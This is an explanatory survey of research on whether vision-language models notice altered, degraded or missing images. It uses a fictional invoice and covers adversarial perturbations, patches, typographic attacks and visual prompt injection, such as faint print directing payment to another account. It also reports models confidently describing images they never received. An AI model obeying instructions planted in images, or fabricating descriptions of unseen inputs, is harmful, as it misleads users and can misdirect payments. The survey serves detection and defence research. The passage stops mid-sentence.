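# Can multimodal models tell when their images or documents have been tampered with?

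## What it means for a model to know that its image was altered

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or, in some products, actions such as mouse clicks. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and operate software from screenshots. Often someone other than the user supplies the image and can tamper with it. A false label, faint computed noise, a printed sticker or a line of written instructions can each change the model's output. Much research is about preventing this, and a narrower line of work is about whether the model can tell that its image was altered.

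"Tell" has a weak and a strong sense here. In the weak sense, some quantity inside the model differs reliably between altered and unaltered images, whether or not the model uses it. In the strong sense, the model can also report the difference or act on it.

### From a scanned page to a language model

When a user gives a VLM a scanned invoice for £4,150 and asks how much is due, the software first cuts the scan into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers), and a connector maps these to the format that the language model uses for words. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes the language model's input as a single sequence, (v₁, …, vₙ, t₁, …, tₘ), in which the v's come from the image and the t's from the user's request. The language model processes the whole sequence together and writes its reply one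 token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image and grid sizes for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. These models divide an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which produces a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. They then average neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives the whole invoice, including the small print, as 256 vectors. No separate program supplies a transcript, so any reading happens inside the network.

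Printed words therefore enter the model by a different route from typed ones, but many of the same components process both later on. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined the attention heads of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model. Attention heads move information between positions in the sequence. The researchers ranked them by how well each locates the right spot in an image during transcription, and separately by how well each copies a phrase from a long typed text. The two top-twenty lists had 13 heads in common for running text, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Disabling the twenty best text-copying heads raised the error in transcribing images of text from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is perfect. Disabling the image-reading heads also damaged text copying, though in the newer Qwen3-VL-2B that took 27 heads rather than 20.

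How deep in a model printed words become usable depends on the model's design. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) compared models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, on photographs before and after their text was painted out. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 were most sensitive in roughly the first quarter of their layers. The Qwen3-VL models, which feed visual features into several layers, tended to peak around the middle, though the exact layer varied between datasets.

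Some VLMs can still distinguish a picture from typed text. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 VLMs an image with a caption that contradicted it, and asked for the content of one or the other. The best models answered almost perfectly. In the models they examined more closely, a simple classifier separated image vectors from text vectors without error before the language model had processed either.

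So the model has information about where words came from, but its architecture has no rule that stops it from following instructions in a picture. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predict the next token. Training can teach a model to favour the user's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that can fail.

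### Five ways to alter one invoice

Someone who means no harm photographs the invoice in a dim stockroom, and the camera loses enough information that the 1 in 4,150 could be mistaken for a 7.

Pixel noise can be just as innocent, since every scanner adds some. An adversarial perturbation is different: a small pixel change, hardly visible to people, that an attacker computes in order to alter the model's output. In the notation of Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

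minimise L(F(X + δ), Y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

X is the image, F the model, Y_target the answer the attacker wants, and L a measure of how far the model's output is from that answer. The bound ε keeps the change small. With p = ∞, it applies to each pixel separately. For example, if ε is 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, a pixel at 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

The formula shows why a model's uncertainty may not reveal tampering. A common choice for L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer. Making L small makes that probability large, so a successful attacker gets the model to give the wrong answer with high confidence.

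An adversarial patch doesn't need to be invisible. The attacker confines the change to one region, such as a sticker in the corner of an invoice, and can alter the pixels there as strongly as the attack requires. A typographic attack requires no computation. For example, someone prints CREDIT NOTE across the top of an obvious invoice, and the model treats the page as a credit note. Visual prompt injection also uses words, but as instructions rather than a false description. For instance, a line of faint print might direct any software reading the page to approve payment to a different account.

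### Four questions about the same page

Someone who asks whether the model "noticed" may mean noticed that the image is poor, that someone altered it, that the alteration was hostile, or that the model's own answer is wrong. The table shows which of these are true for each of the five invoices, and for two ordinary invoices that complicate the comparison.

| Invoice | Poor image? | Altered? | Hostile? | Wrong answer? |
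|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed in dim light | Yes | No, badly captured | No | Perhaps |
| Adversarial perturbation | No | Yes | Yes | If the attack works |
| Adversarial patch | Only under the sticker | Yes | Yes | If the attack works |
| False heading | No | Yes | Yes | Type of document wrong, amount right |
| Written instruction | No | Yes | Yes | Amount right, action wrong |
| Clerk's black bar over the bank details | In one place | Yes | No | No |
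| Sharp scan of unclear handwriting | No | No | No | Perhaps |

An uncertainty score that rises with wrong answers will miss the written instruction, because the model reads £4,150 correctly, with good reason to be confident, and then also follows the planted order. The clerk's black bar causes the opposite problem, a false alarm, because a detector of edits will flag it even though it is routine office work.

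Hostile intent is even harder to detect, because the pixels don't determine why someone made the image. A thief and a supplier that has changed banks could send identical printed notices of new bank details.

### Three places to look, and one outside the model

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. This stated confidence, given in words or as a number, tends to be high. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) tested three vision-language models on three sets of questions about images. On one set, Qwen2.5-VL was confident but wrong on 33% of questions, and unconfident but right on only 9%. When they asked for its confidence in a second turn, after it had answered, those figures became 43% and 2%.

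Output probabilities offer a second reading. Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to each token it produced, and *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages it over the T tokens of the answer:

c = (1/T) Σ p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x).

Here yₜ is the token at step t, y₍<ₜ₎ the tokens before it, and x the image and question. Suppose the model writes the invoice total in three tokens with probabilities 0.98, 0.60 and 0.94. The average is 0.84, high enough to obscure the low probability of the second token. Other methods sample several answers and measure how far they agree. Ding and colleagues found that probabilities and agreement both matched correctness better than stated confidence did on most of their tests, but both needed a threshold fitted on similar data. An uncertainty score is any number of this kind that is meant to rise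 when an answer is less reliable.

A model's activations may hold more information than its stated confidence or output probabilities. To read them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or answer from the activations alone. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, decoded activations from just before the model answered text-only multiple-choice questions. They concluded that stated confidence and output probabilities each capture only part of the information the model represents internally.

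A successful probe shows that information about tampering is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The probe may detect tampering perfectly while the model follows an instruction planted in the image.

An outside detector is a separate program or model that inspects the image, and sometimes the VLM's output too. It can catch an altered invoice when the VLM does not detect the change. That may be all a business needs, but it is not evidence that the VLM has self-knowledge. Probes fall between the two because engineers build the classifier, but the signal it reads comes from inside the model.

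### A report from within or a guess from the page

When a model writes that an invoice appears to have been edited, it may be relying on evidence any reader could see, such as a sticker in plain view. The statement may instead depend on something in the model's own processing that an outsider cannot see. Philosophers call this second case privileged access, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which other people can only infer from outward signs.

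*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a process as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same computation or less. To apply this test to the invoice, one could show a second VLM the same page and the same answer. If the second model spots the edit equally well, the first has shown only that it can use visible clues.

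There is good evidence that some self-reports draw on a model's internal state. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, took activations from just after a low-confidence answer and transplanted them into a run with a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. But the internal state involved here concerns the quality of an answer, and need not carry any information about tampering.

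Research on introspection applies a stricter standard. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires a model's self-report to be accurate, to change when the internal state changes, and not to depend on the model rereading its own output. The report must also come from an internal representation of that state, rather than from the state directly influencing the model's words. Lindsey inserted patterns representing known concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and did not directly demonstrate that the reports came from a representation of the state.

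Researchers disagree about what those detections show. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too, and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart even when given both as options. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are generally sensitive to anything unusual.

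Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, kept the text fixed and asked three models which of ten positions had received an injection. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing, but the models scored below chance when the changes were random and of the same size. The size of the change therefore cannot fully explain the models' accuracy. Zou and colleagues still accept that detecting an anomaly may count as introspection when the report is grounded and internal.

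A general sense that something is unusual would be useful for the invoice, whatever its philosophical standing, but it matters what triggers that sense. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran the injection test on six VLMs. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably named injected concepts, doing so in 35% of trials with a blank grey image and in 3% when the image showed an unrelated object.

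When the researchers injected a coherent visual concept at the image positions, the model described it in 47% of trials as something it had seen, and never reported an injection. When they injected random disturbances there at four times the strength, the model reported an injection in 46% of trials. The experiment changed activations rather than pixels, so the result does not carry over directly to altered images. But it suggests that a model may flag gibberish and still accept a well-formed falsehood as part of the picture.

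### Measuring an alarm

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs: H = −Σ p log₂ p. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to 1 and 7 for the doubtful digit on the dim invoice, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, it is about 0.19 bits. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and applies the same formula to the groups.

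Suppose a detector examines 1,000 invoices, 100 of which have been tampered with. It flags 80 of the tampered invoices and 45 of the clean ones. Recall is the share of tampered invoices that it flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean invoices that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged invoices that were tampered with, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision falls as tampering becomes rarer.

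All three depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, unlike AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

An uncertainty score can be good at finding a model's wrong answers and still be poor at detecting tampering. Suppose a model reads six invoices with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and misreads those at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If each misread invoice is paired with each correctly read one, the misread invoice has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC for finding errors is 0.89. Suppose also that someone tampered with the invoices at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, while the one at 0.9 was only a dim photograph. If each tampered invoice is paired with each untampered one, the tampered invoice has the higher score in four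 of the nine pairs, so the AUROC for detecting tampering is 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

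## Blurred, dark and occluded photographs: do confidence scores respond?

Poor photographs should be the easiest case for an uncertainty score. The score only has to rise as the model's answers get worse, because nobody designed the damage to produce a particular answer.

### What models state about damaged images

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) ran an early test on three commercial models: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They damaged images with random noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, at five strengths each, and asked 36 easy questions, 29 tricky ones and 13 counting questions. Each answer had to include a confidence between 0 and 100% or, for counting questions, a 95% confidence interval. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

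On the easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every level of damage. Confidence also stayed fairly steady as accuracy fell, so the calibration error grew. This error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across the groups in proportion to their size. Results were worst for counting, where the models' 95% ranges usually contained the right number less than a quarter of the time.

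The models' refusals were more informative than their confidence scores. When an image was badly out of focus, the models were more likely to recognise the blur and decline to answer. GPT-4 Vision did this most, and it also had the lowest calibration error. The models had more trouble recognising random noise as damage, and sometimes mistook it for pointillism, a style of painting in small dots.

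Newer models have the same weakness. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports on four models that answered questions from text, video and audio together and labelled their confidence low, medium or high. When the researchers corrupted all three inputs, the share of wrong answers with a "high" label rose from 17% to 32%.

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence in what they see separately from their confidence in their reasoning, which improved calibration across thirteen benchmarks. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) suggests that the stated confidence still depends little on the model's written reasoning. When researchers varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning, its visual confidence hardly changed in about 64–73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, it hardly changed in 70–79% of cases.

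### Token probability in small models

Borszukovszki and colleagues could not read the token probabilities of the commercial models. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, the independent researcher M M Asif Ferdous compared token probability with stated confidence in two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model had to choose the correct dish from four options for each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution), each at three strengths. Including the undamaged photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

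Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Qwen2-VL, condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
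| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability clearly does better overall, but some of these figures are based on few errors. Accuracy on the 100 undamaged photographs was 0.99, so the 0.92 only shows that the one wrong answer ranked below 92% of the right ones. The result for severe glare is better evidence because it is based on about 13 errors.

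Ferdous simulated severe low light by cutting brightness to 15% and adding noise. Accuracy fell to 0.22, slightly below chance, but average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06. Neither measure separated right answers from wrong ones well, and for token probability the margin of error included chance performance.

In a pilot with three prompts and five photographs, only one of SmolVLM's 15 replies contained a usable confidence number. Its token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96, but several of those results were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Under severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and the AUROC for token probability was 0.54.

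Ferdous also tried a standard repair for miscalibrated confidence called temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence value with a single number T. For a confidence p, the usual formula is

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T.

Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged photographs gave a temperature of 0.5, which turns a stated confidence of 0.90 into about 0.99. That matches the model's accuracy on clean images, where the calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same adjustment moved confidence further from the model's actual accuracy, and the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. Temperature scaling also doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so it can't make the score better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

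These results come from one dataset, in a multiple-choice format that gave the models no way to decline. Software produced the damage, which did not include occlusion. The prompt for Qwen2-VL also contained a worked example with a confidence of 85, which may have encouraged the model to give nearly the same score each time.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the low-light result should be treated with caution. Ferdous tested three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same kinds of damage, for a total of 5,700 predictions. The versions differed in size (2 or 7 billion parameters) and in quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters in fewer bits. The table shows averages over the 19 conditions.

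| | 2 billion, 16-bit | 2 billion, 4-bit | 7 billion, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Replies with a usable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

In severe low light, the small 16-bit model scored 0.60 in the follow-up and 0.22 in the first study, although both papers describe the same model, dataset and damage settings. The follow-up accepts a bare reply such as "Beignets" even if the model ignored the requested format. The first study may have marked some of these replies wrong, in which case part of the collapse came from formatting.

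Increasing model size improved token probability as a guide to errors much more than it improved stated confidence. Quantization barely affected accuracy but made token probability a poorer guide. Ferdous then tested whether a fixed alarm threshold would still work on damaged photographs. At that threshold, each model answered 90% of the undamaged photographs. Under severe glare, the small 4-bit model still answered 65% and got 18% of those wrong. The larger model answered 44% under severe glare and 39% in severe low light, all correctly.

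Token probability can work as a warning when a photograph is dark, at least for this model. But a true error rate of around 7% could still produce 39 correct answers out of 39. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the photograph reaches the model.

### Fog and the option to decline

Most tests describe damage as "level 3" or "severe", which makes it hard to know how much of the scene remains. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured fog in metres instead. They calculated each pixel's brightness I from its original brightness J, its distance z and the brightness B of the fog:

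I = J·t + B·(1 − t), where t = e^(−βz) and V = 3.912 / β.

V is the visibility, and β is the density of the fog. At a visibility of 7.8 m, for example, β is 0.5 per metre, so about 8% of the light from an object 5 m away gets through. The distances came from software that estimates depth from a single photograph, so the figures in metres are approximate.

Fauzan and Surya asked five small models to name the object inside a red box in each of 1,000 photographs. When fog reduced visibility to 12–16 m, accuracy fell halfway from its clean-image level to chance. At about 2 m, accuracy was at chance, but four of the models still had an average token confidence of 0.68–0.84 and a stated confidence of 0.61–1.00. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident even on much clearer images.

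For Qwen3-VL-2B, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 m visibility, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 2 m. Confidence was therefore useful while the fog hid only some of the objects. Once nothing was visible, all the answers were guesses, and confidence no longer indicated which would be right. This may explain why token probability looks good in tests with moderate damage and poor in tests with extreme damage. The five standard fog strengths in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to a visibility of 55–110 m and hardly reduced the models' accuracy.

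The same four models responded much better when "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" was one of the options. At 7.8 m they chose it for 85–97% of questions. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B declined only 53% of the time, although two of the other models hardly changed. The type of question mattered even more. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object was a specific thing, such as a bicycle, the four models almost never chose to decline and answered "No" to nearly everything with high confidence.

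Asking a model to reason can also make it less cautious. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which corrupts up to three kinds of input at once, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 96%. When all three inputs were corrupted, the model declined to answer 51% of questions with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 81% without it.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

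Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Suppose someone photographs a kitchen shelf in poor light, asks a model five times what is on it, and gets the answers "a kettle", "it's a kettle", "kettle", "a jug" and "it's a jug".

All five wordings differ, so treating each as a separate answer would give an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The first step is to group answers that imply each other, usually with the help of a small language model. This leaves two meanings, a kettle with a share of 3/5 and a jug with 2/5:

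H = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits.

If all five answers had meant "kettle", the entropy would be zero. The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that differ only slightly. "An electric kettle" implies "a kettle", but not the reverse, so a strict test puts them in separate groups and raises the entropy.

A more basic weakness is that zero entropy only means the model answers consistently. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied misleading images on which Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. They translated the model's internal image vectors into probabilities over words and measured how spread out those probabilities were. When the probabilities were concentrated on a few words, repeated sampling gave much the same wrong answer each time, so semantic entropy stayed low.

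Their remedy is to add faint random noise to the image before each of ten samples, so that answers resting on weak visual evidence are more likely to change. They group the answers by meaning, choose a typical answer for each group, and calculate

u = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(pₖ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs of different groups.

Each w is a group's share of the answers, and d is the distance in meaning between the groups' typical answers. In the kettle example, if the distance between "kettle" and "jug" were 0.5, u would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. On a set of questions that require everyday knowledge, this method predicted Qwen2.5-VL's errors with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for ordinary semantic entropy, and the noise alone accounted for most of the gain.

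An earlier method, VL-Uncertainty, alters the image and rewords the question. Ta and colleagues found that the model's answers varied more with the wording than with the image, so a high uncertainty score may only mean that the model is sensitive to phrasing.

Avestimehr, Aye and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Unreliable Responses in Generative Vision-Language Models via Visual Uncertainty*, removed the part of the image that the question was about and compared the model's output probabilities with and without it. If the probabilities hardly change, the answer probably did not depend on that part. This comparison detected unreliable answers about as well as existing probability-based methods, even when it used only the first token of the answer.

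### A benchmark for different sources of uncertainty

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested many of these scores on newer models. Their main images come from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Five crowd workers had marked why people might answer each question differently, and Wang and colleagues used their votes to build four sets:

- *Image*: 150 poor photographs with clear questions. At least four of the five workers blamed image quality.
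- *Text*: 150 acceptable photographs with invalid or subjective questions.
- *Cross-modal*: 122 cases in which all five workers said that the question was ambiguous, or all five said that the image did not contain the answer.
- *Clean*: 150 cases with little sign of any of these problems.

The next table shows how well each score separated the three problem sets from the clean set. Gemini 3.8 Flash does not provide token probabilities, so only scores based on sampled answers are available for it.

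| Score | What raises it | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: image / text / cross-modal | Gemini 3.8 Flash: image / text / cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.75 |
| Lexical similarity | Sampled answers share few words | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.85 / 0.72 |
| DegMat | Sampled answers do not imply one another | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.70 |
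| LUQ | Sampled answers contradict one another | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.57 |
| VL-Uncertainty | Answers change with the image and wording | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.62 / 0.62 |
| Sequence probability | The whole answer is improbable | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.82 | – |
| Perplexity | The average token is improbable | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.77 | – |
| Mean token entropy | Probability is spread over many tokens | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.78 | – |
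| P(True) | The model gives "True" a low probability in a self-check | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.43 | – |
| BICR | A trained probe reads low confidence from activations | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.54 | – |

Several scores detect poor photographs fairly well. The probe does best, so Qwen2.5-VL's activations contain information that separates poor photographs from clean ones. But its score falls almost to chance on cross-modal problems. P(True), the self-check, gave higher confidence on poor photographs than on clean ones, when it should have given lower. The margins of error, about 0.04 to 0.07, are too wide to rank scores that are close together.

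These figures concern the type of input, and don't show whether a score rises when someone damages a particular photograph or whether it predicts the resulting errors. For that, Wang and colleagues altered clean inputs and introduced two measures. The Uncertainty Reflection Rate (URR) is the share of inputs whose score rises after the change:

URR = (1/n) Σ δᵢ, where δᵢ is 1 if the score of input i rises and 0 otherwise.

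The Hallucination Consistency Coefficient (HCC) is the correlation between the change in score and the appearance of a new error, which means an answer that was right before the damage and wrong after it:

HCC = ((Δ̄₁ − Δ̄₀) / s) × √(n₁n₀ / n²).

Δ̄₁ is the average change in score for inputs with a new error, Δ̄₀ the average for the rest, and s the standard deviation of all the changes. There are n₁ inputs with a new error and n₀ without one. Here is an invented example with five photographs:

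| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Change | New error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | No |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | No |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

The score rises for three of the five photographs, so URR is 0.6. The average change is 0.15 for the two photographs where damage made the answer wrong and 0.10 for the other three, and the standard deviation of all five changes is 0.172. HCC is therefore (0.05 / 0.172) × √(6/25), or 0.14, which means the change in score is only a weak indicator of which answers became wrong.

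Wang and colleagues' results resemble this example. They compared URR with a baseline of about 0.45 to 0.48, the rate at which scores rise when a model answers the same clean question again. For blur, URR averaged 0.67 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.70 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Brightness changes had the weakest effect of the seven kinds of image damage on both models, at 0.61 and 0.60. When the researchers hid the region the question was about, URR was 0.62 and 0.64. Across four models, scores rose clearly more often than they did in repeat answers in 117 of 168 tests with damaged images. The same was true in only 16 of 40 tests with cross-modal changes.

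To count new errors, they used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where the right answers are known. HCC was clearly above zero in only 693 of 1,902 tests, with a median of 0.14. The change in score separated new errors from other answers with a median AUROC of 0.60. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) similarly reports that semantic entropy rose slightly when researchers blurred images or mixed in other backgrounds, but did not distinguish hallucinations.

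### Why scores track errors weakly

Semantic entropy can miss an error when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, a pattern Ta and colleagues described. If damage to an image makes a model mistake a cube for a cylinder in all ten samples, semantic entropy will be zero. The score can also rise when a model becomes less certain but still gives the right answer.

The damaged image's score alone predicted new errors better than the change in score from the clean image did, with a median AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.60. The change is noisier because it combines two scores, each based on only ten sampled answers. It also hides cases in which the model was already uncertain about the clean image. Using the damaged image's score alone is also more practical, because someone who receives a photograph seldom has a clean copy.

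Uncertainty scores may appear to detect poor photographs partly because models give longer answers about them. Models often respond to a bad photograph with a sentence explaining that they can't make it out, but give a short answer when the photograph is clear. Longer answers can vary more in wording, which can raise an uncertainty score.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried to detect poor photographs using only the number of words in the answer. On Gemma 4 12B this gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. To remove the effect of length, they compared only answers of equal length, then separately subtracted the trend linking length to the score, and kept the lower of the two results. The highest remaining AUROC was 0.67 for Gemma 4 12B, 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL.

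Much of the length effect comes from refusals. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of questions about poor photographs and 3% of questions about clean ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 51% and 1%. A refusal is a kind of warning that any user can read, so these models did often respond to bad image quality. When a model refuses, an uncertainty score may add little to the answer itself.

When Wang and colleagues prompted four models to answer in a short phrase, refusal rates on poor photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. With this prompt, answer length no longer beat every uncertainty score on Gemma 4 12B.

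Truncated answers complicate some of the results. The researchers scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which cut off most answers from five of the open models. Gemini 3.8 Flash also had an output limit, which cut short the answers in about 80% of its new errors. Without those cases, the median AUROC for its change in score fell from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance.

### From accidental damage to tampering

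These results apply directly to tampering that only destroys information. A fraudster's black patch over the total on an invoice has the same effect as a thumb in front of the lens. Someone who only wants a model to fail could also darken the photograph, and in the tests above, confidence scores responded less reliably to darkening than to blur or noise.

Good results on blurred photographs are weak evidence that uncertainty scores will detect attacks. Blur and darkness remove evidence without favouring any answer, but an attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer and adds false evidence for it, which can lead the model to give that answer a high probability. An attacker who knows about the uncertainty score can also design the image to keep the score low.

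Ta and colleagues' misleading images come closer to this situation. In one set, the wording of the question suggests an answer that the image contradicts. Semantic entropy predicted Qwen2.5-VL's errors on this set with an AUROC of only 0.54, while Ta and colleagues' full method, which combines image noise with distances in meaning, reached 0.65. Nobody had optimised these images against the model, so a deliberate attack could well be harder to detect.

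The threshold that worked so well for Ferdous's larger model would stop 10% of undamaged photographs, 56% of those with severe glare and 61% of those in severe low light. That is sensible for avoiding wrong answers, but if the threshold were used to detect tampering, these would be false alarms whenever nobody had tampered with the photographs. None of these studies tested whether a score can distinguish such photographs from deliberately altered ones. Wang and colleagues compared each problem set only with clean inputs, and they leave distinguishing the sources of uncertainty to future work.

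## Missing and swapped images: does the model notice?

Removing an image is the most extreme way to tamper with it, and it can also happen by accident, when an upload fails or a program drops the attachment. The model might then receive the question "How much is due?" with no invoice. Because the input contains the user's words but no image vectors, noticing that the image is missing should take no visual skill.

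### Answers about images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions that each refer to a picture and sent them, with no picture attached, to commercial models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage, the researchers' term for a confident description of an image the model never received.

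On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with supporting detail.

Small changes to the prompt made this worse. With a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The same models reported the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interface, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed that advantage. Both additions imply that an image exists, so these tests partly measure how much a model relies on the user's text over what it actually received.

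Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of MicroVQA's microscopy questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, a ratio of about 71%.

That ratio reflects the design of the benchmarks more than whether the model noticed the missing image. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and the prompt told the model to pick exactly one, which left it little room to report that the image was missing. The wording of the questions also contains many clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and on held-out questions it beat every frontier model they compared it with, as well as the average radiologist.

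In another experiment, which bears more directly on noticing, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. The questions were the same as before and the images were still missing, but the model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

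If GPT-5.1 had already been treating the image as missing, being told so should have changed little. The drop in accuracy suggests that it had been answering as though the image were there, and that this helped it use patterns in the questions that it didn't use when openly guessing. But the new instruction also asked the model to write out its reason, which could affect accuracy by itself. The experiment also can't rule out that the model's activations contained a signal of the missing image that didn't affect the answer.

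### Why ordinary training allows this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical explanation. Standard training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer A, given a question Q and an image V. They compare the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images, and show that the difference in average training loss is

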